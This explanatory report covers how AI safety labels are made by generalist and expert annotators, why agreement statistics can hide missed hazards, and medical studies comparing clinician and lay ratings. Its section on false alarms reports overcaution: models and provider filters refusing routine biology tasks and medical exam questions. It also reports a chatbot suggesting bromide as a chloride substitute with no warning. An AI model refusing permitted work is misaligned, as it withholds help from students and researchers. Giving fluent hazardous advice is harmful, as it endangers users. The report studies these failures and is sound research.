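# Annotator expertise and subtle hazards in AI safety labels

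## How safety labels are made and who makes them

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, rely on people for much of the work of judging which answers are harmful. A safety label records one such judgement. It marks a prompt or a model's answer as harmful or harmless, or scores how harmful it is. The people who give these labels are called annotators. They include crowd workers who take small tasks on a website, contractors at outsourcing firms, and specialists whom developers hire for their expertise.

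Any attentive adult can label a racial slur or a request for help with stalking. Answers about drug doses, load-bearing walls or asset valuation are harder to label, because an answer can be fluent and well organised and still harm someone. A subtle hazard is a danger that a careful reader without domain knowledge would not notice. Domain experts, who have professional training and practice in the field an answer concerns, may notice it. People without that training are generalists. Both terms are relative to the question, so a cardiologist who judges an answer about welding is a generalist.

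How often generalists leave subtle hazards unmarked, and what models then learn, depend a good deal on how labels are handled after annotators assign them.

### From annotator to model

The best-known use of labels is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method that uses people's judgements in place of a formula for good behaviour. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes its stages. Annotators compare two answers to the same prompt, or rate a single one. A second model, called a reward model, is trained to predict these judgements and score answers accordingly. Developers then adjust the language model so that its answers earn high scores from the reward model, which means that people's judgements no longer guide the training directly.

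Suppose an annotator compares two answers about pain relief. One, written in warm and tidy prose, recommends two medicines that a pharmacist would know not to combine. The other is curt and refers the user to a pharmacist. An annotator who has never heard of the interaction will reasonably prefer the first answer. That label trains the reward model to score similar answers slightly higher, which makes the language model slightly more likely to produce them. A single label has little effect, but if nearly every annotator lacks the same knowledge, the error repeats in the same direction across thousands of labels, and training rewards the dangerous advice along with the prose.

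Developers also use labels to train guard models such as Meta's Llama Guard, which classify prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. If annotators label the dangerous pain-relief answer "safe", the guard model learns to let such answers through. Benchmarks, the fixed test sets on which developers compare systems, also use these labels. With the same wrong label in a benchmark, a guard model that correctly flags the answer loses a point for a false alarm, while one that lets it through gains a point. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) point out that all these uses assume that human judgements, suitably combined, show developers what a system ought to do, and that researchers rarely test this assumption.

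*WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Allen Institute for AI built WildGuardMix, a dataset of about 92,000 labelled examples, for its guard model WildGuard. Most of the examples are training data, and machines produced most of their labels. The team generated many of the prompts to be either harmful or benign and had GPT-4 label the responses. It used OpenAI's moderation service to label prompts from real chat logs, and GPT-4 to label older prompts written by annotators. People audited 500 items, and their majority vote matched GPT-4 on 92% of the labels for prompts but only 82% of those for harmful responses.

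The test portion, WildGuardTest, has human labels. Three crowd workers from the platform Prolific judged each of 1,725 pairs of prompt and response, and the majority vote became the reference label. Workers had to speak English, have a good record on the platform, and agree with the researchers at least 80% of the time on a screening task, but they did not need any particular professional background. The researchers listed four families of harm in the instructions (hateful or explicit language, malicious uses, misinformation and privacy) and asked annotators to mark anything else that was "harmful by common sense". They then ran GPT-4 on the set and inspected by hand the items where it disagreed with the crowd. This check would not have caught a hazard that both the crowd and GPT-4 missed. Later teams have ranked their own guard models on WildGuardTest, so the models' scores still depend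 on these labels in 2026.

### Who does the labelling

In December 2024 the rules changed for raters at GlobalLogic, a Hitachi-owned outsourcing firm that rates some of Gemini's answers for Google. Until then, raters could skip a prompt if they lacked "critical expertise", for instance in coding or mathematics. Techzine's *Google's Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* gives the example of a niche cardiology question, which a rater with no scientific background could leave to somebody else. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, relaying internal guidance seen by TechCrunch, quotes the new rule as "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge". Raters were instead to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note that they lacked knowledge of the area. They could still skip a prompt if a large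 part of it was missing, or if it contained harmful content that required a special consent form. One contractor objected that the point of skipping had been to "increase accuracy by giving it to someone better".

Google replied that raters judge style and format as well as content, and that their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but are used in aggregate to measure how well its systems work. Android Authority's *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output* (2024) attributes the statement to a spokesperson, Shira McNamara. If the statement is accurate, the ratings do not train Gemini directly, but they do help measure it. Raters who don't know cardiology can judge the style and format of a cardiology answer but not its medical content, so Google learns mostly about fluency and layout from their ratings. Whether that misleads anyone depends on what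 happens to the raters' notes about missing knowledge, which Google's statement does not mention. The ratings also covered general quality, including truthfulness, so the episode bears on safety labels only indirectly.

GlobalLogic is also among the largest employers in *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity. It covered 160 US data workers between April and July 2025, and their median wage was $15 an hour. Of these workers, 87% said they regularly got tasks they were not adequately trained for. More than half of those who worked to an estimated time per task felt it was often too short for accurate work. The organisers spread the survey through social media and worker networks, so people with grievances probably had more reason to answer it. Inadequate training may also mean unclear instructions as often as a lack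 of chemistry knowledge.

Other developers use similar labour on a large scale. ConductAtlas, a catalogue of companies' policies, quotes the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, in which Anthropic describes engaging workers through data platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that between May 2025 and April 2026 roughly 50,000 people vetted by outside vendors generated about 133 million exchanges on Anthropic's human feedback platforms. A workforce of that size must include some doctors and chemists, but their expertise helps only if they receive the prompts that require it.

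In academic work, the annotators are sometimes the researchers' own colleagues or students. Two doctoral researchers in computer science labelled the responses for *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026). One did not know certain obscure harmful phrases. When a response remained ambiguous, the two discussed it and labelled it non-harmful. *SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark of scientific risks, used a more careful process in which three experts with matching academic backgrounds labelled each sample independently, checked its facts against the literature and patent databases, and put it through two rounds of review.

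It is hard to say which practice is typical. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) audited 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology published between 2018 and 2025. It found that authors frequently state their annotators' expertise but often leave out how they trained the annotators, how they settled disputes and how far the annotators agreed, especially when the labels were used to evaluate a model.

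### The argument in four premises

The worry about generalist labelling comes down to this:

1. Some hazards cannot be seen without domain knowledge.
2. Most annotators lack that knowledge.
3. Guidelines and majority votes do not replace it.
4. Training and testing pass on what annotators miss.

If all of this is true, a developer can collect any number of careful, consistent labels and still end up with a model that gives subtly hazardous answers, and with tests that do not detect them.

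*ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) includes an example from finance that illustrates why annotators might need specialist knowledge. A user asks a chatbot for ways to obscure high haircuts in asset evaluations. A banker knows that a haircut is a risk-based reduction in the value of an asset, and recognises a request for help with misrepresentation. Choi and colleagues write that annotators without relevant expertise often struggle with such jargon. A generalist with a search engine and five minutes might also recognise the hazard, since the word "obscure" is a clue, so perhaps non-experts could see such hazards but will miss them at the pace of paid annotation.

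Most annotators plausibly lack the knowledge to recognize subtle hazards, but the evidence is circumstantial: one contractor's rule, a self-selected survey and the recruitment criteria of individual datasets. "Most" is also ambiguous, because an annotator who is a nurse has the knowledge for some prompts but not for the rest.

Guidelines help when their author foresaw the hazard. A developer can list forbidden topics but can hardly list every pair of medicines that people should not combine, and telling annotators to use common sense leaves them with the same problem. Majority voting is a more serious remedy, since combining many imperfect judgements often gives a good one. Whether it does so for subtle hazards is partly a question of arithmetic.

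### Agreement and recall

Researchers usually show that their labels are reliable by reporting how much the annotators agreed, if they report anything. Jafari and colleagues cite a review of major RLHF papers in which most methods sections gave no agreement figures. The simplest figure is percentage agreement, the share of items on which two annotators gave the same label. It overstates reliability when one label is rare. Two people who each flag 2% of items at random will agree on about 96% of them.

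Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Write *p*ₒ for the agreement observed and *p*ₑ for the agreement two annotators would reach by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. Then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

so that 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more annotators. Rao and colleagues report 0.55 for harmful prompts and 0.50 for harmful responses, which they describe as moderate.

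Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ, where *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of annotators and with missing labels, and on a graded scale it can count a 1 against a 5 as a larger disagreement than a 1 against a 2. For scores, researchers also use the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variation that comes from differences between items rather than from differences between raters or noise. It approaches 1 when raters give each answer nearly the same score and the scores differ widely between answers. A rater who is always a point harsher than the others lowers it. The three psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study disagreed widely over chatbot answers, with ICCs between 0.09 and 0.30, below a common minimum of 0.40, and one alpha of −0.203, which means more disagreement than expected by chance.

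All of these statistics compare annotators with each other, whereas recall is the share of truly hazardous items that an annotator or a classifier flags. Calculating recall requires knowing which items are truly hazardous, which is what the labels were supposed to establish. An invented example shows how much agreement and recall can differ.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are hazardous, 15 obviously and 35 subtly, and every annotator flags only the 15 obvious ones. Any two annotators then agree on all 1,000 answers. Chance agreement is 0.015² + 0.985², or about 0.97, and because observed agreement is 1, kappa is also 1. Yet recall is 15 out of 50, or 30%, and adding annotators who miss the same hazards would change neither kappa nor recall.

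If an expert who recognises all 50 hazards replaces one annotator on a panel of five, the majority vote still identifies 15. The expert agrees with each colleague on 96.5% of the items, but the kappa is only 0.45, and a manager who removes annotators for low agreement with the others would remove the expert first.

Voting works better when annotators miss different things, but only if each of them is more likely than not to notice a given hazard. Suppose each of the five independently notices any hazard, obvious or subtle, 30% of the time. The chance that at least three of them do so is

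10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.163,

so the vote catches about 16% of the hazards, or 8 of the 50. One annotator alone would catch 15. A panel of three, the size behind WildGuardTest, would catch 22%, and a panel of eleven only 8%. Voting amplifies whatever the typical annotator does, and here the typical annotator misses.

The team could instead flag an answer whenever any one annotator does. At least one of the five notices a hazard with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. But this rule also flags more safe answers. If each annotator wrongly flags 2% of safe answers, the five together wrongly flag 1 − 0.98⁵ of them, or nearly 10%. The flagged answers would then include 91 harmless ones and 42 hazardous ones, and someone who can tell them apart would have to read all 133.

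| What annotators notice | Rule | Hazards caught, of 50 | Safe answers flagged, of 950 | Kappa between two annotators |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only the 15 obvious hazards, no false alarms | Any | 15 | 0 | 1 |
| Each hazard 30% of the time, independently, with 2% false alarms | Majority of five | 8 | Almost none | 0.11 |
| Each hazard 30% of the time, independently, with 2% false alarms | One flag is enough | 42 | 91 | 0.11 |

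Kappa ranks the panels in the wrong order, at least for a team willing to follow up every flag. The panel with perfect agreement can find at most 15 hazards, while the panel with a kappa of 0.11 could lead a reviewer to 42.

The 83% figure assumes that errors are independent, which is generous. People who lack the same training will tend to miss the same things, and classifiers seem to as well. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) tests Jev, a language model that grades answers for safety, on WildGuardTest. Jev confidently passed 30 of the 267 harmful responses and did not confidently flag any harmless ones. Llama Guard 3 missed 15 of the same 30, but would have missed only about 3 if the two models' errors were independent. These counts rely on the crowd's majority vote to identify harmful responses, so they leave out any hazard the crowd also overlooked.

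Some common practices probably make matters worse. Ghafouri and colleagues describe how developers train reward models on the majority label and filter out or downweight items on which annotators disagree. On the panel with one expert, the annotators disagree on exactly the 35 items where the expert saw a hazard. Ghafouri and colleagues also found that the majority harm label flipped on 18.6% of prompts when they removed the annotators whose answers were most inconsistent. However, this kind of filtering can keep annotators who are consistently wrong about a specialist subject such as pharmacology.

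### Relabelling WildGuardMix

The labels in WildGuardMix itself are similarly unstable. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) had people relabel some of its prompts. The binary label changed for 27.5% of these prompts, with 15.2% going from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. The study does not show that more than a quarter of the dataset is wrong, or that better-informed annotators have corrected it.

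Ferrao and colleagues chose the prompts for their difficulty. They trained three classifiers on a tenth of the training data, applied them to the rest, and kept only prompts whose average predicted probability of harm was between 0.35 and 0.65. About 70% of these were adversarial, meaning that their wording disguises what the user wants. The 27.5% figure therefore applies to 1,275 borderline prompts. Because the prompts came from the training data, GPT-4 and other automatic procedures had produced most of the old labels, so the comparison is largely between human and machine labels.

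The new annotators were six university students, not domain experts. They were about 20 to 25 years old, had a bachelor's degree and some coursework in natural language processing, and did the labelling as part of a course. They used WildGuard's harm categories and spent a median of 57 seconds on each prompt. For prompts labelled by two or more of them, agreement on the binary label was 0.55, measured by kappa.

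Changes from safe to harmful were much more common among adversarial prompts (18.7%) than among plain ones (7.0%), which suggests that the students saw through cover stories. A patient reader can do that without professional training, unlike recognizing a dangerous pair of medicines. The students' labels do seem to be better for training. With everything else held fixed, a classifier trained on them reached an average F1 of 0.811, against 0.800 with the old labels. (F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are correct.) But the benchmarks behind that average include WildGuardTest, whose reference labels also came from generalists. The study provides little evidence either way about subtle hazards.

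There is better evidence that doubtful labels distort testing. *GLiGuard* (2026) reviewed a sample of its guard model's errors on five safety benchmarks and attributed a substantial share to ambiguous or arguably incorrect reference labels. In some cases the model's classification seemed more justified than the label. Developers have an interest in blaming the test, but this result is what one would expect if benchmarks penalise correct flags.

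ExpGuard comes closer to measuring what guard models miss in technical fields. Choi and colleagues built a test set of 2,275 items in finance, medicine and law, in which specialist terms obscure the harm in the harmful items. WildGuard's F1 on responses was 83.1% in law but 62.8% in medicine. The team's own guard model, trained on domain-specific data, scored 86.2% in medicine. Llama Guard 3, trained on general safety data, scored 81.9% on the same medical responses, so general training does not always leave so wide a gap. OpenAI's moderation service scored below 1% overall, probably because it focuses on categories such as hate, violence and sexual content.

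The same project also provides evidence against the argument. Three language models from different companies assigned the initial labels by majority vote, and co-authors with banking experience who audited the finance items agreed with them almost completely, with a kappa of 0.89 for prompts and 0.98 for responses. If models already have the knowledge that generalists lack, developers could get it from the models and would need far fewer experts. The figures probably overstate the models' accuracy, because the bankers could see the models' labels as they corrected them and because the team had discarded items on which no two models chose the same category of harm. The team also lacked the resources to check the medical and legal items, so no clinician or lawyer reviewed them.

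## What makes a hazard subtle

The argument about generalist labelling rests on the premise that people need domain knowledge to see some hazards. How many hazards this applies to depends on what counts as subtle. The definition is based on what a careful reader without domain knowledge would notice, but it doesn't specify how much time that reader has or whether they may look things up.

### Five ways to miss a danger

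A technical term can hide a hazard. Doctors have told parents for decades not to give aspirin to a feverish child because of the risk of Reye's syndrome, a rare but serious illness. An annotator who knows this rule may still mark an answer recommending acetylsalicylic acid as safe if they don't know that it is aspirin. The long name may also have the opposite effect and make the annotator more cautious. An interview from BfR, Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment, uses the same two names to illustrate how people take complicated names as a sign of risk.

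Two products that are safe separately may be dangerous together. Household bleach and ammonia-based glass cleaner, for example, give off toxic gas when mixed, and their labels warn against mixing them. A cleaning routine that uses one in its second step and the other in its fifth may contain no sentence that looks alarming on its own.

An answer can also be accurate in every line but leave out a necessary warning. Instructions for running a portable generator during a power cut are dangerous if they don't say that the generator must stay outdoors, because its exhaust contains carbon monoxide. To notice the omission, a reader has to know already what a complete answer would include. *When Helpers Become Hazards* (2026), a benchmark of safety in daily life, scores answers against a safety warning, so the evaluator doesn't have to think of the warning unaided.

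Some advice is safe for most people but not for the person who asked. The 2026 conference paper *Challenges of Evaluating LLM Safety for User Welfare* (Kempermann, Macharla Vasu et al.) gives the example of a user who wants to get in shape for a big event. The chatbot suggests a moderate calorie deficit, eating at least 1,200 calories a day, and regular exercise. This advice is sensible for a healthy 27-year-old runner but could seriously harm a 17-year-old who has recently finished treatment for anorexia.

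The last possibility is a plausible but wrong detail. US food-safety agencies advise cooking poultry to 165°F (74°C) and whole cuts of beef to 145°F (63°C). A chicken recipe with the beef temperature looks as precise and responsible as a correct one. *When Helpers Become Hazards* found that models occasionally make such mistakes even when giving safety advice.

### The bromide case

A single answer can hide a danger in more than one of these ways. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department worried that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had no psychiatric history. Within a day he was hallucinating and increasingly paranoid, and after he tried to escape, the hospital put him under an involuntary psychiatric hold.

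The man had bromism, a form of poisoning that was common in the early twentieth century, when many over-the-counter remedies contained bromide salts. He had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and decided to eliminate chloride from his diet as a personal experiment. For three months he used sodium bromide he had bought online. His bromide level was 1,700 mg per litre, compared with a normal maximum of 7.3. He recovered over a three-week hospital stay.

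The doctors had no access to the man's conversation with ChatGPT, so nobody can say what it told him. He reported reading there that bromide can replace chloride, and the doctors add that this was "likely for other purposes, such as cleaning". When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what chloride can be replaced with, its reply included bromide. It said that context matters, but it gave no specific health warning and did not ask why they wanted to know. When asked for comment for Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, OpenAI pointed to its terms of use, which tell users not to rely on the output as a sole source.

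The doctors' test is weak evidence about the original conversation, because replies vary with a question's wording and with what came before it. But it shows how such an answer could be labeled "safe". Bromide can replace chloride in some chemical uses, so a chemist who read the question as one about chemistry could reasonably approve the reply. The reply is dangerous because it lacks a warning and the user plans to eat the substitute. Eichenberger and colleagues think it highly unlikely that a medical expert would have suggested sodium bromide to a patient who wanted a replacement for table salt, but that expert would have known the patient wanted it for food.

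### When the danger depends on the user

Kempermann and colleagues tried to measure how much this kind of context matters. They collected about 2,700 Reddit posts on health and personal finance and had a language model turn them into general questions. They kept six questions for each of eight themes, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered them. Separately, people with postgraduate degrees and self-reported experience in healthcare or financial advice invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client had several problems at once, such as debt, isolation and chronic illness.

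OpenAI's model o3 then scored every answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe). The scores were based on how likely and severe any harm would be, and whether the answer had adequate safeguards. In one condition o3 scored the answer for a generic user, and in the other it was given a client's profile and scored the same answer for that client. The ranges below cover the mean scores of the three models.

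| Advice | Generic user | Low vulnerability | Medium vulnerability | High vulnerability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Health | 5.0–5.1 | 5.1–5.4 | 4.0–4.5 | 2.8–3.0 |
| Finance | 4.6–5.0 | 5.4–5.8 | 4.4–4.9 | 2.9–3.2 |

The same answers scored about two points lower for highly vulnerable users, falling from "safe" to "somewhat unsafe". For users of low vulnerability, the generic score was slightly too low.

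In a second experiment, the researchers added one, three or five facts about the client to the question itself, so the answering model could use them. Scores for highly vulnerable users rose from about 3 to almost 4, still a point below the generic score. Scores did not differ significantly between the facts that professionals considered most relevant and those that ordinary users said they would be most likely to mention. The two lists were nearly the same, sharing on average 4.5 of their top five items for health questions, so people without training seem to have a fair idea of which facts about themselves matter.

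The "evaluators" in this study were a single language model, o3, under two sets of instructions, and Kempermann and colleagues did not check its scores against human experts' scores. The size of the drop may reflect o3's behaviour more than the quality of the advice. The professionals had written the high-vulnerability profiles to contain compounding risks, and reading such a profile may make a judge more cautious about any answer. Other judges might also react differently. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 model judges and found that they were generally unlikely to change a rating when the context went against their prior assumptions. Perhaps o3 responded so strongly because the profiles fitted an existing assumption that vulnerable people need more protection.

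The direction of the effect is still plausible, and it limits what experts can contribute. A psychiatrist who reads the exercise plan without knowing about the anorexia has no more reason to flag it than anyone else. A psychiatrist might be quicker to think to ask, but a developer who wants annotators to catch this kind of danger has to give them information about users as well as hire better annotators.

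### Value judgements, harmless errors and false alarms

Some disputes over safety labels don't concern subtle hazards. Two virologists can agree on every fact about an experiment and disagree about whether a public chatbot should help with it. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) describes the acceptable level of risk in such research as a sliding scale set by human values and norms of governance. More training in virology would not settle the disagreement. A harmless factual error, such as a chatbot giving the wrong year for the invention of aspirin, is not a subtle hazard either, even though an expert might notice it and a generalist might miss it.

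A benign question can also contain alarming words. A student who asks how an antidote works will name the poison, and an annotator who doesn't know the field may flag the question. This is the opposite of missing a subtle hazard, but it also does harm, because a model that learns from such labels will refuse to help students, nurses and researchers.

No published study seems to have asked lay annotators and scientists to label the same harmless scientific prompts, so nobody knows how common these false alarms are in safety labelling. The nearest evidence about people comes from research on attitudes to chemicals. *Intuitive Toxicology*, by Neil, Malmfors and Slovic, summarises a survey from the early 1990s of 170 members of the Society of Toxicology and 262 members of the public in Portland, Oregon. The public was much less sensitive to dose, tending to sort chemicals into safe and dangerous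 ones and to equate even a small exposure to a toxic or carcinogenic chemical with almost certain harm. About 30% of the public did not agree that a one in ten million lifetime risk of cancer from a chemical was too small to worry about, and 40% said they did everything they could to avoid contact with chemicals in daily life. In a 2019 survey in eight European countries, the figure for a similar question was almost 40%, according to *Study Finds Almost 40 Percent of People in Eight European Nations*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy.

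An annotator with these beliefs would probably flag too much chemistry, though labeling differs from answering a survey, and annotators have guidelines. The toxicologists were also an imperfect standard. They disagreed sharply about whether animal studies predict effects on people, and those in industry saw chemicals as more benign than those in universities and government did.

People who are too suspicious of some substances can be too trusting of others. Saleh, Bearth and Siegrist (2020), in *Addressing Chemophobia*, point out that consumers may regard essential oils or an eco-labelled drain cleaner as safe because they seem natural. Judging a substance by its origin thus produces both false alarms about synthetic products and missed hazards in natural ones. In other research on household cleaners, Bearth reports that most consumers recognised the most problematic situations, such as unsafe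 storage of drain cleaner, but that irrelevant details also misled them.

A short video may correct some of this. Saleh and colleagues showed Swiss adults one of three videos, each 2 minutes and 40 seconds long. One explained basic toxicology, including the principle that the dose makes the poison, another showed how useful chemicals are, and the third was about black holes. Average fear of chemicals, on a six-point scale, was 2.57 after the toxicology video and about 3.07 after either of the others. Viewers of the toxicology video also answered an average of 5.0 of 7 knowledge questions correctly, compared with 3.9 in the other groups. The researchers measured fear and knowledge straight after the video, so the effect may fade. They also did not test whether viewers got better at recognising real dangers, and a video that makes people less afraid could conceivably make them miss more of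 those dangers.

Wintermute and colleagues measured how often AI systems refuse routine biology work. They gave 16 combinations of model and software 61 tasks adapted from published research, and refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74%. Most refusals came from the providers' automatic filters rather than from the models. With GPT-5.5, for instance, the filter blocked 40% of the tasks and the model itself declined another 4%. They attribute the pattern of refusals largely to surface wording. They argue that refusing these tasks is stricter than the standards of the journals that published the methods, though they do not claim that the tasks are entirely free of risk.

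In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused even more ordinary material, including medical board exam questions on anatomy and pharmacology and standard cases of inherited metabolic disease. The researchers could not tell whether Anthropic's documented biology and chemistry filter was responsible. Neither study traces the refusals to the labels of non-experts. Developers may have chosen to accept many false alarms in biology in return for fewer misses. *SciHazard* measures such errors more systematically, using 600 harmless questions that contain the trigger words of hazardous ones but ask about defence, detection or emergency response.

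### What kind of expertise helps

A developer who wants fewer misses and false alarms could look for annotators with a degree, years of practice, or a talent for looking things up. The psychologists Kahneman and Klein (2009) offer some help with this choice in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*. Kahneman had spent his career documenting the flaws of intuitive judgement, while Klein had studied the successes of firefighters and other practitioners. They expected to disagree about when to trust an expert's intuition, but mostly agreed.

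They treat skilled intuition as recognition. A cue in the situation brings up something in the expert's memory, which supplies the answer. This works only if the environment contains cues that reliably go with outcomes and the expert has had enough practice and feedback to learn them. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise emerges only under conditions that researchers can specify.

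Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, but at first they could not explain how. When researchers questioned them about specific cases, the nurses identified a range of cues, a few of which were the opposite of the signs in adults. Some of the cues had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature, so a rubric written from the textbooks of the time would have omitted them. Long-term political forecasting fails the first condition, and the experts Philip Tetlock studied did no better at it than untrained newspaper readers.

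Experience can even teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who accurately predicted which patients on his ward would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues, and he made his predictions come true by spreading the disease because he did not wash his hands between patients.

A degree alone is therefore weak evidence that someone can recognize a subtle hazard. It shows that they have studied a field, but not that they have repeatedly seen the relevant danger and learned how it turned out. Kahneman and Klein also argue that expertise is usually "fractionated". Auditors, for example, may be good with hard data such as accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Similarly, a pharmacist who fills prescriptions every day may judge common drug interactions well and a rare poison poorly. Annotation is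 a poor way to learn to recognize subtle hazards, because annotators rarely find out what happened to anyone who followed the advice. They may find out how often they agree with other annotators, but this could teach them to share the others' blind spots.

Asking annotators how sure they are won't solve the problem. Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence often reflects the coherence of the available information rather than its quality. A chatbot's answer is usually very coherent, so a generalist may feel most certain about the kind of text they should worry about.

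Experts look things up too. The doctors who treated the man with bromism did not recognise it immediately, but they noticed an odd combination of blood results, consulted Poison Control and a clinical reference work, and worked out the cause by elimination. Their training helped them see that the results did not fit and know where to ask. Kahneman and Klein consider the ability to recognise an anomalous situation a mark of genuine expertise.

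### Whether a search engine would be enough

For some hazards, a patient generalist with a search engine could clearly do the same job as an expert who relies on references. For example, an annotator who doesn't recognize the term "acetylsalicylic acid" has a reason to search for it, and will learn within seconds that it is aspirin.

Other hazards give annotators less reason to check. A generalist can look up whether bleach and glass cleaner are safe together, but only after thinking of the pair, and an answer that mentions ten products contains 45 pairs. A wrong cooking temperature is easy to check, but only if the annotator suspects that number among the dozens in a long answer. A missing warning leaves no words to search for, although comparing the answer with official instructions might reveal it. Some hazards depend on facts about the user that a search can't reveal, such as having just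 finished treatment for anorexia.

*GPQA* (Rein and Bowman, 2023) provides some evidence on how much web searching helps people in difficult fields. It contains 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by domain experts. Other experts, who had or were pursuing a PhD in the relevant field, answered 65% correctly. Highly skilled people from outside the field answered 34% correctly, with unrestricted web access and an average of more than 30 minutes per question. Guessing among the four options would have given them 25%.

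The questions were designed to defeat a web search, so the result exaggerates how much generalists struggle with ordinary safety labels. Most consumer hazards are much better documented than graduate-level chemistry. But the test was easier than annotation in one way, because each question specified exactly what people had to find out. An annotator reading a smooth, friendly answer isn't told what to check. Annotators also don't usually have half an hour. The students who relabelled part of WildGuardMix typically took about a minute per prompt.

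The premise is easier to defend if it means that generalists working at the usual pace will overlook some hazards that experts would notice, not that generalists can never see them. Domain knowledge matters most when a reader has to become suspicious of an answer that looks fine. Once someone has pointed to the two cleaning products or the cooking temperature, nearly anyone can confirm the problem. How many hazards generalists overlook is an empirical question, and the answer may well differ between medicine, chemistry and engineering.

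## Medicine: what clinicians catch and lay readers miss

OpenAI reports that more than 230 million people a week use ChatGPT for advice on health and wellness, according to the journal editorial *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026). Medicine has the most direct evidence on how much generalists overlook, because researchers have repeatedly shown the same answers to clinicians and to people without medical training. But most of these studies asked the two groups different questions about the answers, and asked only the clinicians whether an answer could harm someone.

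### Med-PaLM's two panels

Google gave clinicians and lay people different tasks when it evaluated Med-PaLM, a version of its language model Flan-PaLM adapted to medicine. Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models encode clinical knowledge*, collected answers to 140 consumer health questions from Flan-PaLM, Med-PaLM and a clinician, with one answer from each per question. Nine other clinicians, who did not know the source, judged whether an answer agreed with the scientific consensus, whether it contained anything wrong or left out anything important, and how likely and severe any harm would be. Five lay people in India judged only whether the answer addressed what the user wanted to know and whether it was helpful. One clinician and one lay person rated each answer.

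| Judgement | Who judged | Flan-PaLM | Med-PaLM | Clinicians' answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Could lead to harm | Clinicians | 29.7% | 5.9% | 5.7% |
| Omits important information | Clinicians | 47.6% | 15.3% | 11.1% |
| Contains inappropriate or incorrect content | Clinicians | 16.1% | 18.7% | 1.4% |
| Helpful | Lay people | 60.6% | 80.3% | 91.1% |

The division draws on users' knowledge of what they wanted and clinicians' knowledge of what is dangerous, but it assumes that people can judge whether an answer is helpful without knowing whether it is safe. Someone who has never heard of a drug interaction can't do that. The lay panel ranked the three sources in the same order as the clinicians did on harm, but with only three sources, that could easily be luck. Averages for a whole source also don't show whether the lay people marked down the particular answers that worried the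 clinicians.

Med-PaLM's answers contained inappropriate or incorrect material 13 times as often as answers written by clinicians, yet the clinicians who rated them thought the two about equally likely to cause harm. Most of the errors may have been harmless, or it may be hard to tell from a single answer what an error would lead to. Singhal and colleagues call the harm ratings subjective and note that physicians' estimates of severity often vary substantially.

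### The "Doctor ChatGPT" study

In *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?*, Armbruster, Bussmann and colleagues (2024) had patients and physicians rate answers to 100 questions that patients had posted on a German health website, 20 from each of five specialties. The website's own specialists had already answered the questions, and in August 2023 the researchers had ChatGPT, then running GPT-4, answer each one as if it were a physician. Sixty-four patients rated both sets of answers from one to five stars for empathy and usefulness, without knowing who had written them. Three physicians from the relevant specialty did the same, and also judged whether each answer was correct and whether it contained potentially harmful advice.

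Of ChatGPT's 100 answers, 15 were flagged by one of the three physicians and one was flagged by two. The physicians rated these 16 answers lower than the rest for usefulness (3.93 stars against 4.59) and correctness (3.84 against 4.62). The patients found them no less useful or empathetic than the others. Each answer had about 20 patient ratings, so noise in individual ratings is unlikely to explain this.

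The physicians rated potentially dangerous answers as less useful, but the patients did not. They were asked whether the answer would have helped them, which is close to what developers ask when they collect preferences for RLHF. The patients' star ratings would have given a reward model no signal to score the flagged answers lower.

Armbruster and colleagues conclude that patients cannot recognise the dangers by themselves. This goes further than their data, because they never asked the patients about harm. A patient could have felt uneasy about one sentence and still given the answer four stars for the rest.

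The flags are also less reliable than they look. In 15 of the 16 cases, two of the three specialists saw no potential harm either. The physicians placed 17 flags in 300 judgements, or 5.7%. If they had placed flags at random at that rate, about 15 answers would have received one flag and about one would have received two, which is almost exactly what happened. Fleiss' kappa for these counts is 0.002, so the physicians agreed no more than expected by chance.

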